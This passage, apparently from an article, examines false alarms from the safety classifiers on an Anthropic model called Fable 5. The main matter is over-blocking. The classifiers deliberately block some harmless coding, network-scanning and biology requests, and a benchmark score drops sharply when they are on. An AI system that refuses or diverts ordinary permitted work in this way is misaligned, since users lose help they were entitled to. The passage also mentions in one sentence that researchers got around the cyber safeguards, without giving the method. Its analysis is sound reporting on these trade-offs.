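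The published evidence on false alarms for these models covers the complete safeguards, not the probe alone. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

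Whether a block is an error therefore depends on what Anthropic meant to block. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Debugging and log analysis are "benign", and any block there is probably a false positive. Scanning publicly accessible systems is "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic blocks a large fraction of such requests on purpose, although a network administrator would see both kinds of block as the same failure.

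One of the few available figures comes from outside testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards were in place. If the safeguards caused the whole drop, they changed the result on at least 37.6% of the questions, none of which is a request for help with a weapon. That is hundreds of times the 0.05% flag rate on Sonnet 4.5. The two figures come from different models and thresholds, and from very different prompts, since most chatbot traffic has nothing to do with advanced science.

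Much of that drop was intentional, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When its classifiers flag a query, a less capable model answers instead. By early August, the company had rewritten the rules that define harmful biology, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

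If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier still catches what it should, Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer at least 85% of the biology requests diverted before the update. The remaining 15% include requests the company still intends to divert, such as professional questions about virology and toxicology, and an unknown number diverted by mistake.
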